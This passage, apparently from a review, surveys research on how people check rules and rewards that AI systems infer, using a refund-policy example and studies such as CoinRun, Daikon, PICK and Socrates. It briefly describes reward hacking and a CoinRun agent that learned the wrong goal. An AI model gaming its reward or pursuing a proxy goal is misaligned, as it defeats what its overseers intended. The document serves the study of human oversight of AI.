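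Suppose the manager approves rule A after checking it only against the 40 refund decisions. A would have looked equally good there whichever rule the manager intended, so the probabilities stay at 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. When a customer of six years asks for £450, A and D require the assistant to refer the request, while B and C allow it through. Each pair has a total probability of 0.5, so the assistant should ask the manager, even though the approved rule is clear.

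*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in the original experiments this approach reduced reward hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something its designer didn't want. It also made agents more cautious in unfamiliar situations, so they may pass up good options or interrupt people too often. The method can also give too little weight to people's good judgment. A manager who had considered regular customers before approving a rule would reasonably be annoyed if an assistant acted as if they hadn't.

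### An agent that ran past the coin

Even if the reward is right, a system trained on it may learn to pursue something else. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

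The trained agent played these levels well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", much as the refund log fitted both size and account age.

A reviewer could have read the reward, "10 points for the coin", and approved it with good reason. They could also have watched thousands of training levels without seeing anything to correct. They could have noticed the problem only in a level with the coin in an unusual place.

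More varied training made the error less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the developers placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that corrected its goal by continuing to learn on levels with the coin in new places, without any information about rewards there. Both remedies depend on levels where the coin is not at the end. Such levels are easy to make once somebody suspects that the coin's position is the problem, but a refund system has many more features that could coincide.

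### Rewards that people can read

Before people can approve a reward, the system has to express it in a form they can read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards as computer code. A language model writes programs to explain an expert's behaviour, and an evolutionary search improves them over many rounds. The resulting rewards were accurate on tests that included simulated robots and Android phone tasks, and agents trained with these rewards performed well.

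Code has an advantage over a neural network because people can inspect it line by line and run it on cases of their choice, but it doesn't make the right reward easier to recognize. A program that rewards the assistant for referring refunds above £200 is as short and clear as one that rewards it for referring new accounts.

Weights on named features are also readable, and a robot can use the names to explain what it is unsure of. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tells people which features they have taught poorly and asks for new demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object that more demonstrations put the burden back on someone who has already struggled to teach those features. Their robot asks the person to compare two paths instead.

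The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the user taught well and discards what it learned about those the user taught poorly. A language model estimates from the task description which features are irrelevant, and the robot sets their weights close to zero. The robot then picks two paths that differ mainly in a poorly taught feature, such as how close a coffee cup comes to a person, and tells the user to focus on that feature when choosing between them.

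In simulations, starting with these adjusted weights beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the adjusted weights and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward, and they helped more together.

The sorting step is the weak point because, with the explanations switched on, the robot uses every answer only to learn about the poorly taught features. If the language model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, no answer can correct the mistake. A spurious pattern that held throughout the demonstrations could also be mistaken for a well-taught feature. This would probably happen with size in the refund log, and nothing would prompt the system to ask about it.

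### Testing whether people understand a reward

A reviewer can read every weight and still misjudge what the system will do. In the earlier refund score, weights of 0.6 each reproduced rule C, and weights of 2 each reproduced rule D. Both versions weight the two features equally, so a manager who remembers only that could easily approve the wrong one.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar distinction in an experiment on how closely people's rewards match a machine's. The measures fell into two groups, feature alignment (how similar the person's features and weights are to the machine's) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is).

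The survey questions in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) test both. In one task, participants saw a grid divided into five regions worth between −1 and +1 point per square. They first ranked the regions by value, then picked the path that would earn the most. Picking the path is closer to what a reviewer has to do, since approving a reward means accepting the behaviour it will produce.

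A system can explain a reward by listing the weights, showing examples of good behaviour, or summarizing groups of features under a broader heading. Sanneman and Shah set out a plan for comparing such explanations in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) and reported the results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the task more demanding. Telling them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. For complicated rewards, summaries were the next best aid to understanding and reduced the workload.

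These results favour showing a reviewer the actual weights when there are only a few. With dozens of features, people may only be able to review a summary. They would then be approving the summary rather than the weights, and a summary such as "Be careful with risky refunds" could describe any of the four refund rules.

People may also need to see how a reward affects particular decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from each action, maps of what it was paying attention to, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

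Experts have this difficulty too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked reinforcement learning practitioners to choose which reward function would train a better agent. Participants who saw only the functions chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Some complained that they had to rely on intuition.

The same people chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a person's ranking of different behaviours, and 95% when a chart accompanied the score. The score helps because people can compare two numbers instead of answering a hard question about a formula. But its usefulness depends on the ranking. If every behaviour in the ranking came from situations like the 40 refund decisions, rules A and B would get the same score.

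*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) came closer to testing ratification, although its participants approved changes in behaviour without seeing a written reward. They watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched their corrections. Most participants had to decide whether to accept the new agent, which could be better or worse than the old one.

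The researchers warned everyone that an update might do harm, but people still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Before deciding, one group watched the old and new agents on the board where they had given the corrections, a second watched them on a random board, and a third watched them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. The third group was significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent.

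To find that board, Solomon and colleagues used the true scoring rule, which they had written themselves. A system that learns from someone's corrections doesn't have the true rule. It could instead look for the board where the old and new agents behave most differently, but some of the differences it would have to show the person wouldn't matter to them.

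## Experiments on whether reviewers spot wrong rules

To test how well people judge written rules, researchers need to know which rules are right. Solomon and colleagues had a scoring rule to check against, but refund policies have no equivalent. Computer programs are easier, because a statement such as "this list is always in order" is wrong if a single run of the program breaks it. Several teams have therefore tested reviewers on statements about code and on logical rules for a robot in a game. Their results give estimates of how often reviewers accept right rules and how often they accept wrong ones.

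### Statements inferred from runs of a program

Daikon, a tool for software developers, applies rule induction to programs. It runs a program on a set of test inputs and reports statements, called invariants, that were true every time. An invariant may describe something the program always does or only a coincidence in the test inputs, much as rule A describes a coincidence in the refund log. Developers who want to use the invariants to test later versions of the program must first remove the wrong ones.

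In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students at two South Korean universities to check invariants that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests. Each student received a printout of one of three small Java programs, along with 84 to 127 invariants for it. The students spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants of their own to get to know the program, then had 35 or 60 minutes to mark Daikon's as right or wrong. To build the answer key, the researchers tried to disprove every invariant with 100,000 random tests, another 24 hours of automatic testing and their own manual analysis, and counted any they could not disprove as right.

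| Students and program | Right invariants misclassified | Wrong invariants misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, stack | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Graduates, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduates, polynomials | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Undergraduates, matrix | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Undergraduates, polynomials | 31.7% | 45.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest average error rate for right invariants. Its results table works out at 31.7%, which is also the figure in the abstract, so 39.8% is probably a slip.)

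All six groups did worse on incorrect invariants than on correct ones. Staats and colleagues had expected this, since a student who couldn't think of a counterexample would probably accept the invariant. They were surprised that students also rejected so many correct ones.

It is hard to predict who will review rules well. One undergraduate recognised 7% of the wrong invariants in the polynomial program and another recognised 86%, but neither grades, years of programming nor confidence predicted accuracy to any useful degree. The length of an invariant didn't predict its difficulty either. Still, the students who got the hard invariants right usually did well overall, so some people seem to be better at this. A company would probably learn more about its reviewers from a short test with known answers than from their CVs.

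A few wrong invariants fooled more than 80% of the students. The stack program, for example, has a function that returns the top item, or a special "null" value if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the function returns null exactly when the stack is empty. But a user can put a null on the stack, and the function will then return null even though the stack isn't empty. Staats and colleagues think such invariants are convincing because they match what students expect and only a rare case contradicts them. Rule A would be convincing for the same reason, since many managers expect large refunds to be risky.

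### The same job with a checking tool

Ten years earlier, a study of Daikon had more encouraging results. In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) asked 41 experienced programmers to annotate small programs so that a checking tool, ESC/Java, could verify that the programs would never crash. Some participants started with Daikon's suggestions, 37% to 100% of which were right, depending on the program and the tests. Excluding one program that nobody finished, participants completed the task 71% of the time with help from Daikon or a second tool, and 36% without help. Bad suggestions didn't measurably slow them down. In interviews, most participants who had used Daikon's suggestions said the wrong ones were easy to remove.

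The checker, ESC/Java, most likely explains the difference. It warns users about any annotation it cannot verify, so the earlier participants could start from a warning, while the students in South Korea had to find counterexamples in their heads. The material was no easier for the earlier participants, since both studies used the same stack program. The studies also measured different things. Nimmer and Ernst recorded finished annotations and people's impressions, which don't show how many wrong suggestions participants would have caught unaided.

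Even with the checker, a spurious pattern misled some participants. One program groups items into sets by linking each item to a "parent". In the smaller collections of tests, every parent happened to have a lower number than its child, so Daikon proposed that as a rule. The textbook diagrams provided to explain the program contained the same coincidence, which made it more convincing. Some participants believed the rule and spent time trying to verify annotations based on it. An assistant that illustrated rule A with the eight refunds the manager overrode could mislead the manager in the same way.

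A manager also has no tool like ESC/Java, because software can check a refund rule only against the log, and rule A passes that check. The manager's position is therefore more like that of the students who had printouts.

### Logical rules for a robot

Someone reviewing a refund rule has to judge whether an assistant that obeys it will behave well. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a similar problem using a game of capture the flag. A blue robot had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red opponents. Participants saw a map and a set of rules about where the robot must or must not be at given times. They had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no route could obey them or some routes that obeyed them would lose.

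Participants were right 45% of the time, when picking among the three answers at random would give 33%. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats:

- a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time
- an English translation, with indented lines to show which conditions belonged together
- a decision tree

People liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length of the specification, within the fairly short range tested.

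Participants tended to err by approving specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning route. A manager would make the same mistake by testing rule A on a large refund to a new account, seeing that the assistant rightly refers it, and approving the rule without testing other cases.

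Participants who knew formal methods, the field that uses such logic, scored only a little higher than the others. They were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Little Tricky Logic* that researchers who work with a related logic make errors similar to those of learners.

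In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve on this with active learning, in which people work through material instead of just reading it. They recruited 55 adults and used a simpler game, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near an opponent. Some participants only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Others first had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For half of those who drew routes, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

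| Task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes first | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes first, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three accuracy figures do not differ significantly, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't evidence of progress since 2023, because the game was easier and offered one fewer wrong answer. This time people did not do significantly worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones, but they were again about as confident when wrong as when right.

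Drawing three winning routes doesn't show whether the robot can also lose. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They could follow the rules and still miss a danger that the rules allowed. One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases where the robot obeys the rules and still loses, or having software generate them. Reviewers have done better in some experiments that gave them concrete examples to judge.

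### Programmers judging assertions written by AI

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches recent systems, in which a language model drafts the rules. The researchers tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, one at a time. Each function came with a description of what it should do and an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result lacks some property. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. The researchers selected one right and one wrong assertion for each of 26 functions, and counted an assertion as wrong if it would raise an error on even one correct result.

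Participants recognised 73.9% of the right assertions as right and 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong, so they accepted about half of the assertions they should have rejected. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was right and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Asking reviewers to pass on the cases they felt unsure about therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

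The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the wrong assertion requires two 1s. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% accepted the right assertion for the same function. The error is hard to see without trying a list with a repeat, just as the error in rule A is hard to see without thinking of a loyal customer who wants £450 back.

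For a function that matches parentheses, participants caught the wrong assertion 82% of the time but accepted the right one only 18% of the time, so they weren't simply approving everything. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted how well they did. People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. Taking longer may help, but people who suspect a problem would also spend more time confirming it.

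Ten more programmers then talked through their reasoning. They found errors most easily when they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause and see that a requirement was missing, such as a check that the inputs were whole numbers. They worked through a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the error. They often skipped this step when an assertion looked right. When they relied on a hunch, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

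Kaufman and colleagues set out to study explanations and noticed the gap between right and wrong assertions only during the analysis, so a planned replication would be useful. But the gap is large, and it matches the results for Daikon's invariants and the capture-the-flag specifications. Newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions, though the remaining errors could be easier or harder to spot.

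### What review does to a batch of rules

Suppose a system proposes 100 rules, 40 of them wrong, to a reviewer who is as accurate as these programmers. The reviewer approves about 44 of the 60 correct rules and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. This lowers the share of wrong rules from 40% to about 31%, but the reviewer also rejects 26% of the correct rules.

The general formula is

wrong share after review = w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + (1 − w)a)

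where w is the share of proposals that are wrong, s is the share of wrong rules the reviewer spots, and a is the share of right rules the reviewer approves. If only 10% of the proposals are wrong, review reduces that to 7%. If 70% are wrong, it leaves 62%. Improving the method that proposes the rules would therefore do much more than adding a reviewer of this standard. With the error rates of the six student groups, a batch that starts at 40% wrong ends up between 19% and 34% wrong.

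At the same rates, the manager's approval of a single rule would raise the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.38. That is much weaker evidence than one well-chosen refund request provides.

A second reviewer is of limited help. If both reviewers had to approve each rule and their errors were independent, the share of wrong rules would fall to 24%, but the pair would also reject 45% of the good ones. In practice, their errors would overlap. Nine in ten programmers missed the mistake about repeated items, so a second programmer would probably have missed it too.

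The value of such a review depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the reviewer stops 20 wrong rules and discards 16 right ones. When a right rule is discarded, the shop's manager keeps correcting the same mistake by hand, while a wrong rule that is approved affects every future request it covers. Real reviewers can also amend a rule or ask for more evidence, which the calculation leaves out.

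### Explanations that accompany a rule

A language model that proposes a rule can easily add a sentence to explain it. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether such comments help by showing some assertions without a comment and others with one that was accurate, too strict, incomplete or wrong. Comments gave no overall benefit, and even accurate ones were not significantly better than none.

Incomplete comments were the most worrying. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. Confidence rose from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one. For example, suppose the assistant proposes rule C, which covers only refunds that are both above £200 and from new accounts, and describes it as "sends refunds from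 new accounts to a person". A manager who wants rule B would think that description matched it perfectly and might not read the rule closely enough to notice the £200 condition.

These comments only restated what the assertion did. To catch a spurious pattern, a reviewer needs to know about the evidence, such as which features always occurred together. Staats and colleagues proposed that Daikon give a readable argument for each invariant and point out shortcomings in the tests behind it. The equivalent for rule A would be a note that the log contains no refund above £200 from an account older than 30 days. Such a note seems more promising than a paraphrase, but neither study tested this kind of explanation.

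### Editing a rule instead of reading it

A reviewer who can edit a flawed rule doesn't have to either accept it as it is or lose it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared editing an AI's rules with only reading them, in a study of 43 participants who worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers taught participants a guideline rule but trained the AI on different data, so that its rules conflicted with what participants had learned. One group could only read the AI's decision tree, another could rewrite it by hand, and a third had software that suggested better thresholds or a different structure.

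| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's house-price predictions that people anticipated | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data that matched the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Editors were much better at anticipating what the AI would do, and the other two tasks gave similar results. This is unsurprising because they had written much of its logic themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." But people can know what a rule does without knowing whether it is right. The edits made the AI less accurate on its original data and apparently more accurate on data that matched the guideline, so their value depends on which data represent the real task. A manager who wrongly changes B to A because large refunds feel risky will understand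 the resulting rule as well as one who correctly changes A to B.

The people who could only read the rules did notice some odd patterns. One objected that, in part of the tree, more bedrooms led to a low predicted price. But an odd pattern can also persuade people to trust the AI over their own judgment. When the software kept removing the age of a house from one editor's rules, the editor concluded that it might be best to follow the AI. Both patterns looked strange enough to attract attention, but the size of a refund would not.

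People who edit rules also have many suggestions to approve. In earlier interviews with 14 people, Chen and colleagues found that participants had firm views about which factors should matter but struggled to choose thresholds. In the main study, participants accepted about 90% of the software's suggested edits, and one said she accepted a heart-rate threshold because she wasn't familiar with the numbers. Similarly, a manager might be sure that new accounts need a review but not know whether "new" should mean 14 days or 30.

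The experiment had no group that could approve or reject rules without editing them, and it didn't measure how many wrong rules people caught. It therefore supports letting reviewers edit rules to understand them better, but doesn't show whether editing makes reviewers better at rejecting wrong rules.

### From code and logic to plain language

People did no better with the English version of the robot's rules than with the formulas, so the notation alone doesn't seem to explain these results. That English was a stiff, line-by-line translation of nested conditions, and a manager will read ordinary English such as "refer refunds from accounts under 30 days old", which is far easier. But in both cases, the harder part is working out what follows from the rule in situations that its wording doesn't mention.

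In some respects the manager has an easier job than the participants did. The manager knows the shop and its customers, made the corrections, and may remember why. The standard is also less strict than for assertions, which count as wrong if they fail on a single peculiar input. A refund rule is probably good enough even if it mishandles one odd request a year, so many of the errors that reviewers missed in code would matter little in a shop.

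Other differences make the manager's job harder. The programmers had a written description of the right behaviour, the students had the program itself, and the players knew exactly what counted as winning. The manager has to compare a rule with wishes that nobody has written down. Many plain-language rules are also vague. An assertion has one meaning, but whether "be careful with suspicious requests" is right can depend on the executor. Participants also knew that some of the statements were wrong, and in both robot studies they earned money for each right answer. A manager who has just approved 50 sensible rules in a row may read the next one less critically.

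The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to refund rules or style guides. It is safer to predict that reviewers will misjudge wrong rules more often than right ones, because this happened with students, the general public and professional programmers, although the 2024 robot study did not find it. The studies show at least as consistently that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A business that wants its own figures could slip a few deliberately wrong rules into each batch and count how many its reviewers approve.

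## Experiments that ask reviewers to judge cases instead of rules

The manager can choose between the four refund rules without reading them. Judging two requests is enough to tell the rules apart: a £250 refund to a five-year-old account and a £40 refund to a ten-day-old account.

| Rule | £250, five-year-old account | £40, ten-day-old account |
|---|---|---|
| A: above £200 | refer | pay |
| B: account under 30 days old | pay | refer |
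| C: both | pay | pay |
| D: either | refer | refer |

A manager who would pay the £250 without a review but check the £40 wants rule B. Both requests are discriminating cases, and the manager decides requests like these in ordinary work. The £250 request gives the manager an example of a loyal customer who wants a large refund. A manager who only read rule A would have to think of such a customer to find the rule's fault.

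Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate rules, so two answers can separate four rules and three can separate eight. But with so few questions, a single careless answer selects the wrong rule. A mistake on the £250 refund would select D, and a mistake on the £40 refund would select C. A manager who decides 95% of cases correctly would get both right, and so select B, about 90% of the time.

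### How PICK narrows down the candidates

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built a tool called PICK that works this way but allows for slips. A language model turns a person's written request into several candidates, usually about four. PICK merges any that mean the same thing, computes cases on which the remaining candidates give different results, and shows these cases two at a time. The person accepts each case, rejects it, or marks it "unsure".

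When the person accepts a case, every candidate that covers it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. When the person rejects a case, the candidates that cover it get a downvote, but the others get no upvote, so no candidate can win just because others were downvoted. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The process ends when only one candidate remains and it has enough upvotes, or when no candidates remain.

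Suppose that accepting a case means "refer this refund to a person", and that the manager wants B. The downvotes might build up like this:

| Request | Manager's decision | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £250, five-year-old account | pay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| £40, ten-day-old account | refer | 2, out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| £300, three-year-old account | pay | | 0 | 1 | 2, out |
| £90, twenty-day-old account | refer | | 0 | 2, out | |

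B ends with no downvotes and two upvotes. This takes four cases instead of two, but one mistake can no longer eliminate B. Prasad and colleagues raised the limit from one downvote to two because many people in pilot studies eliminated every candidate under the lower limit.

### Choosing from a list or judging cases

Prasad and colleagues first tested PICK on regular expressions, patterns that tell software which strings of text to accept. Everyone read a description of what each pattern should accept. One group of 50 chose from four candidate patterns or answered that none was right. Two more groups of 50 judged cases in PICK, one with the candidates visible and one without. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right answer.

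| Text to accept | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b, with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names for variables in a program | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Both groups that judged cases did significantly better on the a-and-b words and the dates. On times, only the group without the list did significantly better, and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for the study's 12 comparisons. (The paper's text calls the differences on times insignificant, but its table gives p = 0.024 for this one.) No difference on variable names was significant, and seeing the list made no significant difference.

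Judging cases helped most where a wrong candidate looked right. For dates, 19 of the 50 people who had only the list chose a pattern that allows 31 April but not 31 January. This error is hard to find in a long string of symbols, but most people would reject 31 April if PICK showed it to them. Experience with regular expressions didn't prevent mistakes. Of the 13 people in the list-only group who used them regularly, none got both the words and the dates right.

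The robot studies described earlier also had people work with examples, but participants had to draw the routes themselves, and accuracy hardly changed. PICK finds the case that someone reading the rule would overlook, so reviewers don't have to do that difficult step themselves.

A second study used access-control policies, which determine who may view or change something, such as a student's grade. Each problem had one right policy and three wrong ones. One of the wrong policies allowed too much, another allowed too little, and the third allowed a different but overlapping set of requests. (D, C and A differ from B in the same three ways.)

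| Policy | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The improvement was significant in both groups for accounting documents, only in the group with the list for grades, and in neither for servers.

People who judged cases were also two to four times as likely to eliminate every policy, whereas those who chose from the list more often accepted a wrong one. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and did not test its significance. A right policy was always available, so eliminating every policy was a mistake, but it is usually safer than accepting a wrong one because the person knows that the problem is unsolved.

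The third study used linear temporal logic, which is closely related to the logic in the robot studies. People without training in it judged sequences of coloured lights and reached the right formula in 56% of attempts. In two earlier studies, people who knew the logic had written the right formula for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. PICK's advantage was clear on only one of the three problems. PICK's users also had an easier task, because they only had to identify a formula already among the candidates, while the trained people had to write one. The study does show that people can select a formula they couldn't read.

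### Where judging cases falls short

People without the list still made many errors, averaging 70% accuracy on regular expressions and 67% on access policies. Those who chose from the list averaged 40% and 44%. Participants also had a written description to check each case against, which the manager lacks.

Prasad and colleagues had no reliable record of how long people took. In the temporal-logic study, people who reached the right answer typically judged 8 cases when there were 3 candidates, and 14 to 16 when there were 7 or 9. At 8 cases per rule, a manager with 100 rules to approve would have to judge 800 cases.

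The right rule may also be missing from the candidates. On the dates problem, about two thirds of PICK's users correctly eliminated all four wrong patterns. Users can do this only if the cases expose the fault. If the manager really wants to review accounts under 14 days old, B would survive if the only new accounts in the cases were a week or ten days old. PICK selects cases on which the candidates disagree, so it would include a 20-day-old account only by chance unless one of the candidates had a different threshold. The cases also don't test any scope that all the candidates share, such as whether the rule applies to another branch.

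Some cases are hard to judge. Prasad and colleagues point out that an access request keeps the same simple form however long the policy becomes, but a database query may return a table too large to check at a glance. A case can also separate the candidates without giving the person much information. For example, the date 10-10-2012 doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, while 22-04-2012 does.

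In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative for such cases. Their tool, Socrates, asks multiple-choice questions about a kind of input. For example, when a table has several rows for the same user, it asks whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the output for a specific input. The gap was widest for photographs, where people had to find every relevant face or object.

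This is consistent with the results for PICK, whose users only accept or reject a finished case. It suggests cases help when they are small and easy to answer. For refunds, a Socrates question might be "Should the assistant refer refunds above £200 to long-standing customers?" One answer would cover many requests, but the manager might think of a typical £250 refund and forget about one for £5,000.

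Socrates also found the right program in every simulated test, while older methods failed on 15% to 24% of tasks. But the simulated user never made a mistake, and the right program was always among the candidates. Socrates eliminates a program as soon as it conflicts with one answer. If people answer 88.5% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would get four in a row right only 61% of the time. A manager using such a tool would need a way to recover from a wrong answer, which PICK provides.

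### Letting a failed case change the policy

Castle and Rubeck start with one incomplete policy, which they call a sketch, instead of a set of candidates. Cases arrive one at a time and show what the policy is missing, so their workflow can produce a rule that nobody had proposed at the start.

When an expert sees a wrong output, they supply the right one and explain the difference. Suppose the shop had approved rule A and the assistant paid a £60 refund to a week-old account. The manager might say that the request should have gone to a person because the account was new. This remains a proposal until an operator, who may be the same expert, approves both the correction and the smallest general rule it justifies. The coding agent then revises the policy, the code and the model's instructions together, and the operator reviews the new wording.

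The agent sees only the failure it is working on, so it cannot write a policy that simply lists all the known cases. Before the next case appears, the new version must pass two checks:

- Software runs the current case and a selection of earlier ones, and compares the results with the approved outputs.
- A person or a capable model compares the same results with the written policy, in case the software's check has missed something.

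The team also occasionally discards the code and rebuilds it from the written policy. If the new code fails on cases that the old code handled, the policy probably leaves out something that people had already approved.

Castle and Rubeck demonstrated the workflow with CatSynth, a made-up application that recommends cat breeds. In one example, an owner with an allergy wanted a large, fluffy, affectionate cat. The program suggested a Persian, which met all three preferences. The approved answer was a Siberian, which in the application's data also suits people with allergies. This case distinguishes a policy that only ranks breeds by preference from one that first removes unsuitable breeds. The operator approved the general rule that a preference never overrides a hard restriction.

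After eight such cases had changed the policy, Castle and Rubeck tested three ways of carrying the lessons forward. All three versions passed the eight approved cases, but they differed on 21 withheld ones:

| What the coding model had to work from | Withheld cases passed |
|---|---|
| The original policy and all the approved cases | 14 of 21 |
| The revised policy, with the code rebuilt from scratch | 17 of 21 |
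| The revised policy and the existing code | 16 of 21 |

The revised policy did slightly better than the raw cases, which is some evidence that the approved rules contained more information than a list of examples. But the difference was only three cases and could easily be chance. Castle and Rubeck tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on made-up data with the cases in one order. In a separate run, the model had the complete policy from the start and passed all 21 cases.

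The most useful evidence on approval comes from the drafts that reviewers rejected. One approved case established that an owner who often travels should get the tag "avoid needy". The coding model's draft also made the tag affect the ranking of breeds, although no approved case had yet settled whether it should. A later case did give the tag such an effect, so the model's guess was plausible, but it was unapproved when the model made it. An operator who checked only the current case's output would have accepted the draft.

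The run doesn't show how often an operator would approve a bad correction, because Castle and Rubeck had decided the right outputs in advance. Choosing "the smallest general rule" also takes judgment, because the £60 refund equally supports a rule about new accounts and one about small refunds to new accounts. A second case, such as a £150 refund to another new account, would help the manager choose between them.

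### Can language models write the cases?

Software can find the cases where the rules "above £200" and "under 30 days old" give different results, but it can't do this for a rule like "be careful with suspicious requests", because people disagree about which requests it covers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much reasonable interpreters disagree about a given case.

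A similar problem arose earlier in programming tools. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) rules out computing exact distinguishing inputs for ordinary programs and instead uses tests written by a language model to clarify what the user wants. For plain-language rules, a model can write the whole situation for reviewers to judge.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, came close to PICK's method. They gave GPT-5 pairs of policies on the same subject and asked it for situations that comply with one and violate the other, where possible. Simulated people with different outlooks then judged whether each policy permits each situation. For one policy and one situation, the disagreement score is

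d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average judgment, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits". If everyone agrees, d is 0. If they split three to one, it is 0.75, and if they split evenly, it is 1. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all the situations.

On 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with scores from human raters, with 30 people judging each policy. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse, so working through cases seems to help models too. But the human raters judged real campus controversies, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-5's situations distinguish between policies when people judge them. The correlation is also only moderate and comes from policies on a single topic.

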